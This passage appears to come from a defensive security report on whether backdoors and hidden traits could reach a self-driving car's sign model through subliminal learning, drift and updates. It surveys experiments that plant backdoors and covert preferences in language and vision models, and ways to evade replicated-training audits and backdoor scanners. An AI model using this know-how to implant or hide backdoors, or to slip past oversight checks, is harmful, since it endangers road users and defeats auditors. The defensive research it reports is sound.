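Researchers also disagree about which kinds of training allow a trait to pass to the student. Many experiments train an adapter, a small set of added numbers that restricts how the model can change, instead of adjusting all the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that training all the weights failed to transfer a preference in three language models. Nief and colleagues found the same and concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of adapters.

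*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the amount of data explains much of the difference. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student that trained all its weights named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one that trained only the smallest adapter did so 87 per cent of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective than adding new examples. Retraining the whole sign model would therefore make it harder to influence than training a small adapter in each car, but a large fleet collects enough images that an analyst shouldn't assume full retraining makes the model immune.

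Feng and colleagues also found that penalties on weight changes strengthened transfer in students with large adapters. Engineers use similar penalties to prevent forgetting, so keeping the sign model close to its June weights this way could also strengthen transfer from a model related to those weights. This remains untested in driving models.

The signal can be easy to destroy. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), whose findings the forum post summarises, traced it to the few places where teachers with different preferences would continue the text differently. These made up about 5 to 8 per cent of the training data. Ignoring them during training suppressed the transfer, and training on them alone preserved or strengthened it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* notes that shuffling the numbers within answers or paraphrasing the data also destroys the signal. A car would film an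 attacker's image from changing distances, through rain and with sensor noise, which could alter the image far more than paraphrasing alters a text.

Other models are less sensitive. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Finding out how much transfer survives a car's camera therefore requires a test with that camera and that model.

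### What passes through images and ordinary outputs

Hatami and colleagues tested models that process both images and text. Their teacher model, which preferred a certain animal, counted the coloured shapes in pictures and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. A student model with the same starting weights trained on those pictures and numbers. It later chose the teacher's animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than a control student did. A preference can therefore pass to a student through training that uses pictures, but here the teacher still wrote the numbers that the student was trained to produce.

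An attacker may pass on a different trait from the one intended. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers alone and then examined how they represented unrelated photographs. In 53 of 56 students, these representations had shifted towards the teacher's topic, and the shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated it. When asked in text which animal they loved, students of a cat-hating teacher named the cat in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. An attacker who wanted a car to treat pedestrians in a particular way might only make its model more responsive to pedestrians in general.

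More specific behaviour can also pass from teacher to student, though less reliably. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random network, the student learned a useful amount from the teacher's detailed probabilities but only the answer format from its finished answers. Whether anything dangerous passes to the student can therefore depend on whether it sees the teacher's probabilities or only its answers.

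Zhang and Chen's result may be the most relevant to a driving model because they removed the spare outputs. They trained a network to recognise both digits and clothing, then made a malicious teacher that confused trousers with sandals. The student started from the same clean checkpoint and copied only the teacher's digit outputs, on digit images. Small convolutional networks, which are common for image tasks, passed on almost none of the confusion. A very narrow network of a simpler type passed on about 41 per cent of it, and wider versions passed on less. In the version with spare outputs, transfer weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the start, so a more extreme teacher isn't necessarily more effective. These networks were tiny by driving standards, but the result gives a reason to doubt that a sign model's ordinary outputs would carry much of an unrelated driving behaviour.

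### Whether the trait lasts

A fleet that had picked up a trait in December would train on clean snow images in January. The closest evidence on what would then happen to the trait comes from Vo and colleagues, who passed a preference for owls along a chain of ten students, each trained on numbers that the model before it had generated. The teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. Because each student began as a fresh copy of the original model, the experiment measured how the trait faded from copy to copy. An analyst of the January update would need to know how well a trait in one model withstands further clean training, which the experiment didn't test.

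In the same experiment, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls altogether when the researchers removed the model's usual opening instruction, although measurements inside the network still showed a shift towards the trait. Nief and colleagues also found that transfer weakened or vanished when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. Similarly, a driving model might acquire a trait from one kind of road scene but not show it in tests on another, so auditors could miss it.

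### Whose outputs the car learns from

In all these transfers, the student received targets or other feedback from the teacher. The forum scenario has no such feedback, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Li and colleagues show that, with a squared-error loss, the student's own output minus the teacher's drives its update. If a car uses its own current output as the target, this difference is zero on every image, including the attacker's, and the weights do not change. In the two-weight model, the step becomes *M*(student − student), which is zero no matter where the car's weights have drifted.

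This gap remains even if, as the post argues, the car's outputs on the attacker's images are nearly the same as the malicious model's. The trait is transmitted through the small part that differs, and the car's own model never produces that part. In the post, the car trains to match its own previous outputs, which changes the model little. If an older copy of the car's model supplies the targets, training pulls the weights back towards that copy, which the attacker did not shape.

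Some forms of self-training do produce a non-zero gradient. For example, the software might turn an output of 80 per cent "stop sign" into a firm label and train on it, which strengthens the car's guess whether it is right or wrong. An attacker could exploit this by supplying images that the car misclassifies, but that is ordinary data poisoning and doesn't require a malicious related model.

In self-supervised learning from video, the model predicts the next frame and the camera then records what actually appears. The recorded frame is the target, so the gradient is generally not zero, and someone who controls part of the scene controls part of the target. The theorem still doesn't apply, because the target is a recorded picture rather than the malicious model's output. It would apply only if the recorded frames matched that output despite changes in distance and light. Even then, the trait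 would have to pass from frame prediction to steering, and Zhang and Chen's convolutional networks passed almost nothing between two tasks. An analyst should treat video targets as a way for outsiders to influence training, but shouldn't assume that knowing the starting weights makes that influence much stronger.

The theorem's condition is easier to meet where one model learns from another. In distillation, an attacker would have to tamper with the company's teacher model. In the method from *FedADAS*, a compromised vehicle could influence the others through the outputs it shares. The experiments with detailed probabilities suggest that different starting weights would not necessarily protect those other vehicles.

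Training on a model's own outputs isn't a complete defence if another model scores them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes student models that trained only on their own texts, which a judge model had scored. The judge's hidden trait reached the student in 17 of 48 experiments. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. A company that lets one model score another's simulated driving should therefore record which checkpoint each model was built from.

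A manufacturer can test its exposure without creating a dangerous model. Engineers could train one relative of the June model to have a harmless quirk, such as confusing two rare signs in a simulator, and train a matched relative without it, much as Hatami and colleagues did with their control teacher. They would then run the fleet's normal update process with material from each relative and compare how often the updated models show the quirk. Running the test once from the June weights and once from the January weights would show how much protection the drift between them provides.

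## Measuring how far a model has moved from its base

An engineer who says that a model "has drifted" may mean that the cars see different images, that the model's weights have changed, or that the model gives different answers. An analyst comparing the June and January sign models should measure all three, because one often changes a lot while another changes little.

### Measuring data, weights and behaviour

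One way to measure data drift is with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It does badly on images unlike those it trained on. If an autoencoder trained only on June's images, and *E* is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, the change in the data is

*D* = *E*(January images) / *E*(June images)

An error of 0.002 on June's images and 0.006 on January's would give a *D* of 3. Muralidhara and colleagues used such errors to tell driving conditions apart, with autoencoders of about 142 kilobytes each. The autoencoders separated daytime scenes from a mixture of night, snow, rain and fog without a mistake. On computer-generated scenes in five conditions, they identified the condition correctly 77 per cent of the time, but mistook 46 per cent of the clear-day scenes for rain. They also distinguished real daytime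 pictures from artificial ones well, so a high *D* may reflect a difference that has little to do with driving.

For weight drift, the analyst can calculate a relative distance for each layer *l*:

*d*ₗ = ‖*w*ₗ′ − *w*ₗ‖ / ‖*w*ₗ‖

Here *w*ₗ is the list of June weights in that layer, *w*ₗ′ is the January list, and the double bars stand for straight-line length. If the June weights have length 10 and the update moves them a distance of 0.5, the relative distance is 0.05. The stored batch normalisation averages need the same comparison.

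To measure behaviour, the analyst shows both models the same *N* test scenes and calculates the rate of disagreement:

*R* = (scenes on which the two models answer differently) / *N*

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each gets 950 of 1,000 signs right but they make their 50 mistakes on different signs, they disagree on 100 signs, or 10 per cent. An overall *R* can also hide a change that affects only stop signs at night, so the analyst should calculate *R* for each class and condition. Some disagreement is training noise, which engineers can estimate by running the January training twice, with the images in a different order each time, and comparing the two results.

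### Why the measurements can disagree

The first snowfall raises *D* even though no weights have changed. A large change in the weights can also leave the model's answers the same. Many networks use a function φ that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If an engineer doubles all the weights and biases leading into a layer that uses φ and halves the weights leading out, the answers stay the same. The layer's relative distance is then 1, which looks like a very large change, but *R* is zero.

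Training leaves much more of this freedom than such tricks suggest. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for directions in which they could move a trained network's weights without changing its outputs on a given set of images. Changing one layer at a time in small networks that read digits, they found that such directions made up 16 to 64 per cent of the dimensions of the second and third layers. In one example, they could typically move the weights about 300 times as far in these directions as in random ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

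Much of the freedom to change weights without changing outputs came from neurons that stay inactive on many images. The weights leading into such a neuron can change in ways that affect the output only when an image activates it. This makes security analysis harder, because a trigger could be such an image. Two models might produce the same outputs for every scene in a fixed test set and still produce different outputs for a marked stop sign.

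In a driving experiment, by contrast, less weight drift went with more forgetting. In *Principles of Catastrophic Forgetting for Continual Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, Kalb (2024) trained a network to label every pixel of daytime street scenes and then trained it further on night scenes by four methods. The weight distances below measure how far apart the old and new networks' full lists of weights are after each list is scaled to length 1.

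| Training method | Weight distance | Points lost on daytime scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.20 | 31.3 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 0.16 | 29.2 |
| Copying the old model's outputs | 0.23 | 28.2 |
| Rehearsal with old images | 0.25 | 10.2 |

Rehearsal moved the weights furthest but preserved by far the most of what the model had already learned, so ranking these updates by weight distance would have made the safest one look the most disruptive.

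This can happen because the damage depends on the direction of the movement as well as its distance. Near the end of training, a small shift Δ in the weights raises the loss on the old scenes by about ½Δᵀ*H*Δ, where *H* describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a model with two weights, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, moving the first weight by 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss. Moving the second weight five times as far, by 0.5, adds ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125, a quarter as much.

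*Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to explain a similar result. A network that learned five image tasks in turn ended closer to its first-task weights than one that kept training on all the tasks seen so far, yet it was worse at the first task. Centred kernel alignment, a popular measure of similarity between networks' internal signals, was also a poor guide to forgetting, since it hardly changed after short training even though accuracy on the earlier tasks had collapsed.

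### The loss barrier

Another way to compare two models is to test blends of their weights, as Neyshabur and colleagues did. With June's weights *w* and January's weights *w*′, the blends (1 − α)*w* + α*w*′ form a straight line as α goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max *L*((1 − α)*w* + α*w*′) − ½[*L*(*w*) + *L*(*w*′)]

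Suppose the June model has a loss of 0.20, the January model 0.22, and the worst blend of the two 0.35. The two models' average loss is 0.21, so the barrier is 0.35 − 0.21 = 0.14. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero.

The definition in *BUMP* (2026) requires the two end losses to be about equal, which matters when a model has forgotten something. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) instead subtracts the height of the straight line between the two end losses at each point. If the loss on sunny scenes climbs steadily from 0.20 in June to 0.80 in January, the *BUMP* formula gives a barrier of 0.30 and the *AlphaWiSE* formula gives zero, although the loss has quadrupled. An analyst who is told that there is "no barrier" therefore needs to know the two end losses, the formula and the scenes.

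Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made the barrier a standard tool in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of an untrained network on the same images, in different random orders and with different random alterations. They tested 30 blends of the two and ignored any barrier below 2 percentage points of error. A small digit-reading network stayed below that threshold. In all the larger networks, the worst blends did no better than guessing, even though the two copies had started with identical weights.

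The result changed when the researchers copied the network slightly later in training. One network for small photographs passed the test if it was copied after 3 per cent of its training, and a larger one passed after 20 per cent. The forum post *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* therefore understates what an attacker needs when it treats shared initial weights as the natural condition for a low-loss line. In larger networks, the models also need to share the early part of training.

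### Lottery tickets and rewinding

The same experiments led to a revision of Frankle and Carbin's lottery-ticket hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a sparse sub-network that can match the full network when trained alone from its initial values. Frankle and colleagues confirmed that the usual search for such sub-networks fails in larger networks. In a 50-layer network for classifying photographs, the sub-network selected by the search reached 73.7 per cent accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network, while one chosen at random reached 73.1 per cent.

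They solved this by rewinding the remaining weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. The 50-layer network's sub-network began to match the full network when they rewound it to a point about 5 per cent of the way through training. The successful sub-networks were also the ones whose copies had no barrier between them.

In larger networks, the initial weights therefore don't determine the trainable core that the forum post relies on, so an attacker who knows only those weights knows less than the post assumes. These experiments don't test whether the core survives a move from sunny roads to snow, because both copies always trained on the same images. Plain fine-tuning on new weather does cause catastrophic forgetting, so the forum reply that the core could hardly change without such forgetting offers a fleet little reassurance.

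### Barriers between successive updates

Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the data between training stages. They trained a network on one task, then continued from that checkpoint either on the next task alone or on both tasks together. The tasks were digits rotated by a further 22.5 degrees each time, or new classes of small photographs. The first task's loss stayed low along the straight line in weight space from the first checkpoint to the jointly trained networks, but rose along the line to the networks trained on later tasks alone. A shared starting point was therefore not enough to preserve the old behaviour. It did matter for joint training on the photographs, where starting from different initial weights produced a loss barrier, but no such barrier appeared for the digits.

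If engineers mixed sunny pictures into the sign model's winter training, its loss on sunny scenes is more likely to stay low along the line from the June weights to the January weights. The analyst should measure the loss barrier separately on sunny and snowy scenes.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with the same data order and all other random choices identical, but changed one copy slightly. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. Pretrained networks were far more stable, though their stability depended on the task, and some language models became less stable with more pretraining. Distance and barrier rose together in some settings but not in others, so an analyst can't infer one from the other.

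*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) confirms that the later two copies split, the lower the loss along the straight line between them. When they split late, the sharpness of the loss surface still varies along the line, even where the loss is nearly flat. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-loss straight lines typically require either shared early training or reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. *AlphaWiSE* adds that even a shared checkpoint doesn't guarantee a line without a barrier, and recommends measuring the loss along the line, which took 11 loss calculations in that work.

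The first update after release may deserve the most attention. *FreeMOCA* (2026) measured barriers between successive versions of a model that classifies malicious software. The first update produced barriers of 0.258 on one dataset and 0.146 on another, where later barriers fell to about 0.001. A traffic-sign model learning about snow might follow a different pattern, because the training method in *FreeMOCA* was designed to keep successive versions connected and each update added new classes.

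Blending can also create a version that nobody has examined. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that some blends of two successive models did better across old and new tasks than either model alone. A manufacturer might reasonably release such a blend. Its weights would lie between June's and January's, but the analyst would still have to test its behaviour, including its response to any known trigger.

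### Whether drift spares the early layers

The other forum reply was that the attacker's effect might be in early layers, which drift changes little. The post's evidence came from language models, where training one early layer was enough for subliminal learning. For this to apply to a self-driving car, learning from new road conditions would have to leave the early layers of its vision network mostly unchanged.

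Kalb's thesis allows a fairly direct test. Kalb first trained a network on Cityscapes, a set of daytime, dry-weather scenes from European cities, and it scored 72.0 on that dataset. Kalb then fine-tuned separate copies on night, rain, snow and fog, keeping the same 19 classes throughout.

| New condition | Score on it before fine-tuning | Daytime score after fine-tuning | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
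| Night | 10.5 | 45.9 | 26.1 |
| Fog | 33.4 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Snow | 23.1 | 42.2 | 29.8 |
| Rain | 30.4 | 38.8 | 33.2 |

To find where the change occurred, Kalb passed daytime images through the first layers of the fine-tuned network and then through the remaining layers of the original. A poor score meant that the fine-tuned layers now produced signals the original network could no longer use. The score dropped sharply when only the first few layers came from the fine-tuned network. It recovered considerably after the first block of layers and then declined gradually.

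So in this network, changed weather disturbed the layers that, according to the reply, it should have left unchanged. This is probably because early layers respond to simple properties that weather alters, such as colour, brightness and fine texture. It may also be why night did the least damage, although the original network performed worst on it. Average brightness was 83 in the daytime scenes, 60 at night and over 130 in snow and fog, and the night scenes were also the most similar to daytime in fine detail. Brightness cannot be the whole explanation, because rain, at 110, was closer to daytime than snow or fog and still caused the most forgetting.

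Much of the disturbance came from the stored batch normalisation averages. Kalb recalculated them using both old and new images, without changing any weights. The rain-trained network's daytime score rose from 38.8 to 58.2, and the night-trained network's rose from 45.9 to 58.6. At least about half of the apparent forgetting was therefore reversible without further training. The first batch normalisation layer had the largest effect.

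Freezing the early layers didn't solve the problem. With the first layer frozen during night training, the daytime score was 43.6, slightly worse than without freezing, because the disturbance moved to later layers. Freezing much more of the network raised the daytime score to 53.1 but cut the night score from 43.6 to 32.5. A manufacturer's assurance that the early layers are frozen is therefore weak evidence of how the whole model behaves.

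The reply is stronger in other cases. When Kalb taught a network new classes of object instead of new weather, the early layers stayed usable and most of the change was near the output. An update that adds a new type of road sign might follow that pattern. The original training also affects how much the early layers change. When Kalb combined broad pretraining, training images with varied colours and a different normalisation method, the early layers changed much less, and the drop in daytime score shrank from 26.1 to 9.1 points after night training and from 33.2 to 8.0 points after rain training.

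Besides the update from daytime to mixed bad weather, Muralidhara and colleagues, at the German research centre DFKI, fine-tuned one model on artificial scenes of day, night, fog, rain and overcast daylight, in that order. The final model scored 29.48 on night scenes, compared with 77.77 for a model trained only on night. It scored 74.77 on day scenes, compared with 83.56, although it had learned day first. The model best preserved what resembled its latest training, and lighting seems to have mattered more than how long ago it learned a condition. This fits Kalb's finding about simple image properties, but it tests the reply only indirectly because the study did not examine which layers changed.

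The two studies undermine the claim that changed conditions leave the early layers unaffected, at least in ordinary convolutional networks. But neither tracked a planted trait or backdoor through the update, and they don't show that an effect located in those layers would disappear. The recovery after the first block suggests that some of what the early layers pass on remains intact.

### What the measurements can support

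| Measurement | What a large value supports | What a small value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The cars are meeting images unlike those in earlier tests, so the analyst needs new test scenes. | The company may have retrained the model on similar images and changed its answers. |
| Relative distance per layer | The update changed this layer, which tells the analyst where to look more closely. | A short move in a sensitive direction may have changed many answers. |
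| Disagreement on fixed scenes | Earlier findings about these scenes need checking again. | The models may differ on scenes outside the set, including those with a trigger. |
| Loss barrier | The models are not linearly connected on these scenes, so the analyst shouldn't treat them as near-copies. | The January model may still have forgotten something, depending on the formula and the scenes. |

None of these measurements alone can show that a backdoor is gone. A disagreement rate or loss barrier calculated on unmarked signs could be the same whether or not the backdoor survived. A large weight distance isn't proof either, because the update may have moved the weights in directions that don't affect the backdoor.

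For a known trigger, the direct test is the attack success rate on marked signs, but even a low rate may not last. Kalb restored much of a network's lost daytime skill by recalculating its stored averages. In a longer sequence, the daytime loss shrank from 33.2 points after rain training to 27.8 after further training on night scenes. Those experiments did not include a backdoor, but an ability that seems lost can partly return without any training on it. The analyst should therefore repeat the trigger test after every recalibration and every update.

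## Finding conclusions that depend on fixed data and seeds

By January, only some of the conclusions in an auditor's June report on the sign model are still supported. To identify them, the analyst can note which weights, training data and random choices each conclusion depends on.

### Marking the conclusions

For each conclusion, the analyst checks whether the auditor's evidence would still support it if the company trained the released weights further, trained on different images, or repeated the original training with another seed. The analyst considers each change separately and marks any conclusion that would lose its support as dependent on the weights, the data or the seed, respectively.

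Suppose the June report says that none of 500 stickers made the model misread a stop sign. The auditor tested one set of weights, and each of the three changes would produce another set, so this conclusion gets all three marks. The report also says that the company's training method produces models that are about 96 per cent accurate, based on five runs with different seeds. That conclusion would still hold for another seed but not for different images. A third conclusion, that the cars reject any update without the company's digital signature, doesn't depend on the model and needs no mark.

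If the report doesn't record the seed or the exact dataset, the analyst should assume that the conclusion depends on them and mark it. The analyst should also mark any conclusion drawn from testing a single supernet configuration, because the car may switch to another. A marked conclusion may still be true, but it needs new evidence.

### What repeated seeds measure

Researchers often repeat an experiment with several seeds and report the average. For example, in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) trained five initial models for each of two image collections. Such repeats measure training noise, but not how much a result would vary with other images, because every run on a collection uses the same images.

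Suppose that a measured attack success rate varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of σ_D, and from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ_S. If the analyst averages over *s* seeds on one dataset, the standard deviation of that average is

√(σ_D² + σ_S² / *s*)

With σ_D at 10 percentage points and σ_S at 2, the uncertainty from a single dataset is 10.2 points with one seed and 10.0 with a hundred. The hundred results would differ from one another by only about 2 points, so the analyst might think their average very precise. Five independent datasets with one seed each would reduce the uncertainty to 4.6 points. Those datasets would have to represent the conditions the cars will meet, so five samples from the same sunny week wouldn't help.

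Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give an example of how much the data can matter when the seed stays the same. They trained a classifier to sort news headlines into 41 categories and changed only how many recent months of headlines it learned from. When the training data grew from one month to twelve, overall accuracy fell only from 54.09 to 53.15 per cent, but accuracy on world news fell from 59.00 to 25.56 per cent and accuracy on travel rose from 52.30 to 62.26 per cent. Repeating the one-month training with more seeds would not have revealed either category's change.

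An analyst of the sign model should therefore ask for training runs on several datasets, such as images from different winters and regions, with at least two seeds for each. Differences between seeds on one dataset show the training noise, and any larger differences between datasets come from the data.

### Auditing by repeated training

Repeated training can also help analysts check whether a company or its supplier trained a model as agreed. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who sends training data and instructions to a cloud provider. The provider could secretly train on other data and return a model with a backdoor. The customer can't inspect the training on the provider's server, but can ask other providers to repeat part of it.

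The customer divides the training into stretches of *k* steps and saves a checkpoint after each. For some stretches, the customer sends the same starting checkpoint, data and instructions to all *n* servers and measures the distance between each pair of returned models. Honest servers should return similar models, and a model with an added backdoor should stand out. With eight honest and eight malicious servers, there are 120 pairs, of which 28 join two honest servers. The customer finds the 28 most tightly clustered distances and tests statistically whether the main server's distances to the others fit that cluster.

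The servers must use the same starting weights, data, network design, training algorithm, learning rate and number of steps. They may use different seeds, and their hardware may introduce small differences, because the method allows for some training noise. Less noise builds up over shorter stretches of training. However, an attacker may choose the seed deliberately. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can implant a backdoor just by choosing the order of clean training examples, so an auditor should record the order too.

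Across 15 experiments, Jia and colleagues classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. The one mistake was an honest server classified as malicious. The researchers compared the models' behaviour by masking parts of test images and recording how the answers changed. For a network trained on German traffic signs, even attackers who knew how the customer compared the models could not make theirs pass as honest. Comparing the models' weights was less reliable, because a malicious server could keep the distances between them small by training with a lower learning rate.

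The method needs several independent providers. In the main tests, it took about six honest servers to exceed 95 per cent accuracy, although a modified test worked with five servers in total. The method also failed when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, because the honest models then differed too much. Large, fast weight changes would therefore make an update harder to audit.

Checking only part of the training also leaves gaps. If an attacker needs to manipulate only one step out of *T*, and the customer repeats *m* stretches, the chance of catching the manipulation is

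*m* × *k* / *T*

One of the researchers' training runs had 45 stretches. If an attacker added a backdoor in a single step, repeating nine of the stretches would give a 20 per cent chance of catching that step. Doing so on 15 extra servers would use three times as much computing as the original training. The real chance may be higher, since the backdoor might fade unless the attacker reinforces it.

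The audit checks only a stretch of training, so it doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when that stretch began. When Jia and colleagues started from a backdoored checkpoint, the method correctly cleared the servers that had trained honestly from there. The January update could therefore pass while the June backdoor remained. The audit also can't detect poison in customer-supplied data, because every honest server would learn from it in the same way.

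Jia and colleagues didn't study vehicle fleets, but their requirements suggest what a fleet's training log would have to contain:

- the starting and final checkpoints, including the stored batch normalisation averages and the optimiser's saved state
- the exact images and labels after all filtering, with digital fingerprints to reveal later changes
- the training code, learning rate, batch size and number of steps
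- the seed and the order of the images
- in federated learning, every car's returned change and the rule and order in which the server combined them

A company that retrains centrally could keep such a log, but a car that labels its own images and then deletes them could not, and its labels couldn't be reconstructed without the weights it had at that moment. Federated learning makes checking harder still because it keeps images on the car, and an outside server can't repeat the car's training without them. If these records are missing, an analyst should mark any claim of honest training as unverified.

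### Backdoor scanners

A scanner searches a finished model for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a widely studied scanner, calculates for each class the smallest change to images that makes the model assign them to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so its target class should need an unusually small change. The scanner's anomaly index measures how far the size of a class's change lies from the median, in units of the typical spread. If the median size is 50, the spread is 5 and one class needs a change of 30, that class's index is 4. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. TABOR, another scanner, works similarly but gives more weight to changes that look like a compact sticker or symbol.

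Both scanners need a setting for how often the change must succeed. Their designers recommended 99 per cent, which suits a fresh backdoor that works nearly every time. At this setting, Li and colleagues found that both scanners gave average indices above 2 for models with each of three kinds of backdoor and below 2 for clean models. After they updated the backdoored models once with clean data, Neural Cleanse missed all three kinds and TABOR missed two. A clean scan in January could therefore mean that the backdoor has gone or that it has become too unreliable for the scanner to detect.

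An obvious remedy is to lower the required success rate. Li and colleagues tried this on a standard set of small photographs, and the table gives their average indices. Each range covers the averages for the three kinds of backdoor.

| Required success rate | Neural Cleanse, clean models | Neural Cleanse, backdoored models | TABOR, clean models | TABOR, backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.52 | 2.44–3.35 | 1.84 | 2.01–3.11 |
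| 75% | 1.26 | 1.64–3.38 | 1.90 | 1.86–2.89 |
| 50% | 2.27 | 1.53–3.23 | 1.34 | 1.52–3.02 |
| 25% | 1.53 | 1.28–1.70 | 3.31 | 1.51–2.41 |

At the 50 per cent setting, Neural Cleanse gave clean models an average index of 2.27, high enough to count as infected. At 25 per cent, TABOR gave them an average of 3.31, higher than its average for any of the backdoored groups. The clean models' scores don't rise steadily as the setting falls, so an analyst can't correct this by raising the cutoff. The 75 per cent setting worked better, but both scanners still missed one kind of backdoor.

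These figures are averages over five models, so they don't give the share of clean models that a scanner would wrongly flag. The experiment shows that lower settings make the scanners unreliable, but it doesn't measure how well those settings find a faded backdoor, because the backdoored models in the table were fresh.

Scanners can miss backdoors that a malicious trainer deliberately made weaker, as well as those that have faded. Jia and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse missed half the models with these deliberately weakened backdoors. An analyst should therefore compare a scanner's score with scores from known models. Engineers could apply the sign model's updates to some clean models and some with a harmless test backdoor, then scan them all. If the two groups' scores overlap, the scanner's result for the January model has little value.

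### A guarantee for a fixed training set

Mathematical guarantees can rule out whole classes of poisoning attack, including attacks nobody has tried. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by having many separately trained models vote. The method divides the training images into groups using a fixed rule, such as the sum of each image's pixel values, and trains one classifier on each group. Adding or removing one image affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

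If the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result cannot change unless an attacker adds or removes more than

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

images. The brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 34 of 50 classifiers vote for "stop" and 10 for "yield", and a tie would go to "stop". After 12 changes the worst possible result is 22 votes each, so "stop" still wins. Replacing an image counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.

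On a German traffic-sign dataset with 39,209 training images, Levine and Feizi combined the votes of 50 classifiers and guaranteed that at least half of the test answers would stay the same if up to 20 training images were added or removed. The vote was 89.2 per cent accurate without poisoning. With 100 classifiers, each had too few images to learn from, accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent, and the guarantee for the same share of answers covered only four changes. Even 20 changes is a small number for a fleet that collects images from thousands of cars.

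The guarantee holds for one training set, one grouping rule and one input image. It also requires deterministic training, so that the same images always produce the same classifier. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the images and setting each classifier's seed. The method also covers backdoors if the trigger doesn't already fool classifiers trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes.

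If the January images arrive, the company has to train on the new set and count the votes again. It must also keep the groups separate. Fine-tuning all 50 classifiers from the single June model would break the guarantee, because one poisoned June image could have influenced the starting weights of every classifier.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, offer a guarantee for a single model, without voting. They calculate a range for each weight that contains every value that poisoning within the assumed limits could produce. Suppose a weight starts at 0.5 and the training algorithm subtracts 0.1 times a gradient. If poisoning could push the gradient anywhere between 1 and 3, the new weight must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The next step must allow for every starting value in that range. After training, the analyst checks whether any weights within the final ranges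 would change the model's answer.

The calculation holds the data order, initial weights and training settings fixed, and Sosnin and colleagues state that its guarantees are valid only under those assumptions. They can relax the assumptions, but this requires more computing and widens the ranges, whose width is already a problem. For a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, the quick method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact method reduced this to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general exact method for ordinary training, which can confirm a guarantee whenever one exists. Exact methods remove the excess width, but new training data still requires a new calculation.

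*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes an application that closely resembles the January update. The researchers trained a network on five driving videos to predict steering angles from camera images, then fine-tuned its later layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting. They calculated limits on the steering error if an attacker had slightly altered some of the new labels, up to 300 in one case. Such a calculation could put an upper limit on the harm from poisoned winter labels, but it starts from a known checkpoint and would miss a backdoor already in it.

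### A guarantee for data that arrives over time

A fleet's owner may have no idea how many poisoned images an attacker could submit. Wang and Feizi therefore limit the attack by time instead of number. If data collection ends at time *t*_end, and the first and last poisoned examples date from *t*_first and *t*_last, they define

earliness = *t*_end − *t*_first + 1

duration = *t*_last − *t*_first + 1

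For an attack that ran from September to November, with collection ending in January, the earliness is five months and the duration three.

The defence trains a new classifier each month on the most recent *n* months of data and has the latest *k* classifiers vote. An attack with an earliness of τ, meaning it began within the last τ months, can affect only the last τ classifiers. The result is therefore safe if, among the older classifiers, the winner leads every other class by at least τ votes, or τ + 1 if a tie would go to the other class. Suppose 24 monthly sign classifiers vote and the attack began within the last six months. If 14 of the 18 older classifiers vote for "stop" and 4 for "yield", the attacker can raise "yield" to at most 10 votes, so "stop" still wins.

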